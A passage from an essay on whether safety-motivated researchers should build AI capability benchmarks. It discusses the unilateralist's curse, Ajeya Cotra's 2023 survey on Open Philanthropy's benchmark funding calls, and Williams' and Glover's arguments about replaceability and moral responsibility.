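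In their model, N people can each carry out a project, and each wants to do so only if it does more good than harm. Each estimates the project's true value, V, with some random error. If V is negative, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks it is positive is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Here F(x) is the probability that a person's error is less than x. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

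The fact that somebody would build a benchmark is very weak evidence that anyone should build it. Suppose a proposed benchmark is equally likely to have a value of 1 (good) or −1 (bad). If there is one potential builder, learning that this person is willing to build it raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 84%. If there are ten, learning that at least one is willing raises the chance only to 55%.

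Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a careful person can allow for this without consulting anyone by assuming that their own decision is the one that matters, which means assuming that everyone else has decided against the project. In a version of the model where projects are neutral on average, a person should act only if they estimate the project's value to be above 0.54 when two people are deciding, and above 1 when four are.

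This advice makes it hard to take encouragement from replaceability. Your choice changes little if another team would build much the same benchmark. It matters if no other team would, but then the other teams' restraint is a reason to doubt your judgement.

But the other teams may never have judged the project, because they lacked the money or didn't think of it, so a builder should find out why nobody else is doing it. The model also assumes that people make independent errors, whereas safety researchers read the same forums and talk to each other. Having more potential builders would then raise the risk of a mistake by less than the formula predicts, but consulting them would also correct fewer mistakes. Everyone in the model also cares about the common good. If a company would build the benchmark for profit, restraint by safety organisations won't prevent it.

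Beliefs about what a rival would do can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat. A benchmark builder who assumes that companies already have an equally good internal test could make a similar error.

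Some critics think people worry too much about the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in any group of agents, regardless of what the agents are like. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

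Letting any one objector stop a benchmark would cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide for everyone. A majority vote avoids both problems. Bostrom and colleagues consider it a plausible remedy, though they note that another voting procedure might work better.

### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra tried something close to a vote in 2023, before launching Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks and a second call for other research on the effects of language models. Citing the unilateralist's curse, Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra asked them whether the calls would do more good than harm, leaving aside other uses of Open Philanthropy's resources.

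Thirty people replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Nobody chose the plain "negative" option. Only 16 said they instinctively liked the plan, and 11 felt torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four with no idea. Soares thought there was a good chance that the tests would create a false sense of security or miss the real problems. Even if the tests worked, nobody had a workable plan for responding to the dangerous capabilities they found. Soares would have preferred work on hard limits for current AI methods and on alternatives to those methods. Tests could help enforce such limits, but Soares didn't expect people to use them that way.

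Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned in favor of the grants but worried that they would pay for research into more capable agents. Habryka thought that spending $5 million on training leading models in many game environments would be bad, but that training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance. The launch slides partly addressed this worry by excluding projects to build more capable agents. They also suggested keeping some benchmarks private.

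Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. The choice of whom to ask matters more. Cotra tried to include academics, policy specialists, employees of AI companies and people with different outlooks, but everyone on the list already worked on AI risk. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include everyone the decision affects, which for AI would mean the general public.

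Cotra's position may also have influenced the answers. The email began by stating that Cotra wanted to launch the calls, and it included an argument that the benefits outweighed the harms. Respondents gave their names to Cotra, who had a lot of influence over grants in their field. A forum commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey. Supporting the programme doesn't mean supporting every benchmark, since someone could favour the calls and still object to a contract like the one Epoch AI signed with OpenAI.

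The survey provides no evidence for replaceability. Cotra told the respondents that the work would probably bring superhuman AI closer, but argued that it could also convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and make it possible to adopt precautions that take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities. Cotra did not argue that another funder would pay for the same benchmarks, which would have fit poorly with the claim in the call that good ones were scarce. The 25 people in favour were therefore endorsing the cost-benefit defence.

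### George's job offer

A builder with accurate estimates and the support of colleagues may still face the moral objection that what other people would do doesn't excuse what you do. The best-known example is in Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

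A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. In the displacement formula, the substitute's q is greater than 1.

Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". On the utilitarian view, George must give up a conviction around which he may have built his life, just because another chemist has different plans. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, but he did not think integrity should always decide the matter. In another example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought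 the utilitarian was probably right that he should.

George is in much the same position as someone who has spent years trying to slow down dangerous AI and then writes research tasks for an AI company because a less careful contractor otherwise would. A utilitarian would ask whether the careful contractor's tasks help the company less, while a critic like Williams would ask how the work fits with the builder's convictions. But most safety-motivated builders don't think measurement is wrong. METR's staff believe the public should know what AI can do, so building a benchmark expresses their convictions, which weapons research could never do for George.

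Williams's view can even help defend a builder, because he thought it could matter whether a harm comes about through someone else's decision. George would be doing weapons research himself, whereas a benchmark builder writes tasks and a developer decides whether to use them to make a more powerful model. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, treats the developer's decision as one more effect of the benchmark and, by the same reasoning, subtracts the effects rival builders would have had anyway. A critic who blames the builder for developers' choices but ignores those of rival builders has to explain why the two should be treated differently. One possible explanation is that the builder can foresee how developers will use the benchmark and chooses to help them anyway. This explanation is most convincing when the developer is paying for the benchmark.

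MacAskill offers a different defence of taking a controversial job. If Sophie, the petrochemical engineer in his example, causes no more emissions than her replacement would, she makes nobody worse off, whereas killing one person to save five clearly harms the victim. But this defence holds only if the worker displaces someone else. A benchmark that is built in addition to others, rather than in place of one, and speeds up AI may leave some people worse off than if its builder had not made it. MacAskill also doesn't extend his argument to reprehensible jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard, however replaceable the worker. Kuhn goes further and warns people never to use replaceability as a general answer to the objection that good ends don't justify the means.

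### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). He distinguished the excuse that an action makes only a small difference from the excuse that it makes none.

To test the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if 100 coding benchmarks together bring AI forward by ten days, no builder can dismiss their tenth of a day as too small to notice.

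It is harder to answer the excuse that an action makes no difference at all because someone else would do it. A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought this response usually fails because the description of the act has to include the relevant circumstances. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone accepted such work when an equally qualified person would otherwise do it, and the answer is still that it would make no difference.

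Glover preferred to look for side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, while the rival who takes the job might not have done useful work otherwise. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues, and a scientist who takes the job despite disapproving of it may lose self-respect or get used to deceiving people. A safety researcher who declines to build a benchmark could likewise work on alignment instead, and would be freer to criticise companies that train on such tests.

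Side effects can also build on one another, which Glover called a spiral. For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more likely to succeed, so more people vote for it next time. Some of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems would probably have refused to work for OpenAI directly. If a few of them had refused publicly, others might have found it easier to do the same, until the company had trouble recruiting. Each of them could then have become much harder to replace. Glover admitted that people usually can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, so a builder should weigh the possibility like any other uncertain effect.

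Replaceability arguments also raise a problem of fairness when builders have agreed to hold back. Suppose several teams agree to keep their tasks private, and one then publishes its own because a company is about to release something similar. Glover thought that failing to do your part was unfair only if it made things harder for the others, as when someone stops helping to push a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think fairness matters even when nobody else is burdened.

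If the side effects are too small to change the result, Glover thought people should accept the excuse and do the work. Refusing would keep them uninvolved but probably leave other people worse off. He applied this to Williams's examples, and argued that we can admire the character of someone who refuses without thinking the refusal was right. Many philosophers would disagree. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends utilitarianism but acknowledges that philosophers now widely reject it, largely because of a few influential objections, including Williams's.

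Glover also considered what would happen if everyone adopted his view. Most people reason carelessly and tend to favour their own interests, so they might use the excuse when it doesn't apply. He concluded that people who rightly accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet would be awkward for safety-motivated builders, who justify their benchmarks by what the public learns from them. They could instead publish their estimates of who would have built the substitute, how good it would have been and when it would have arrived, so that critics can check whether the excuse applies.
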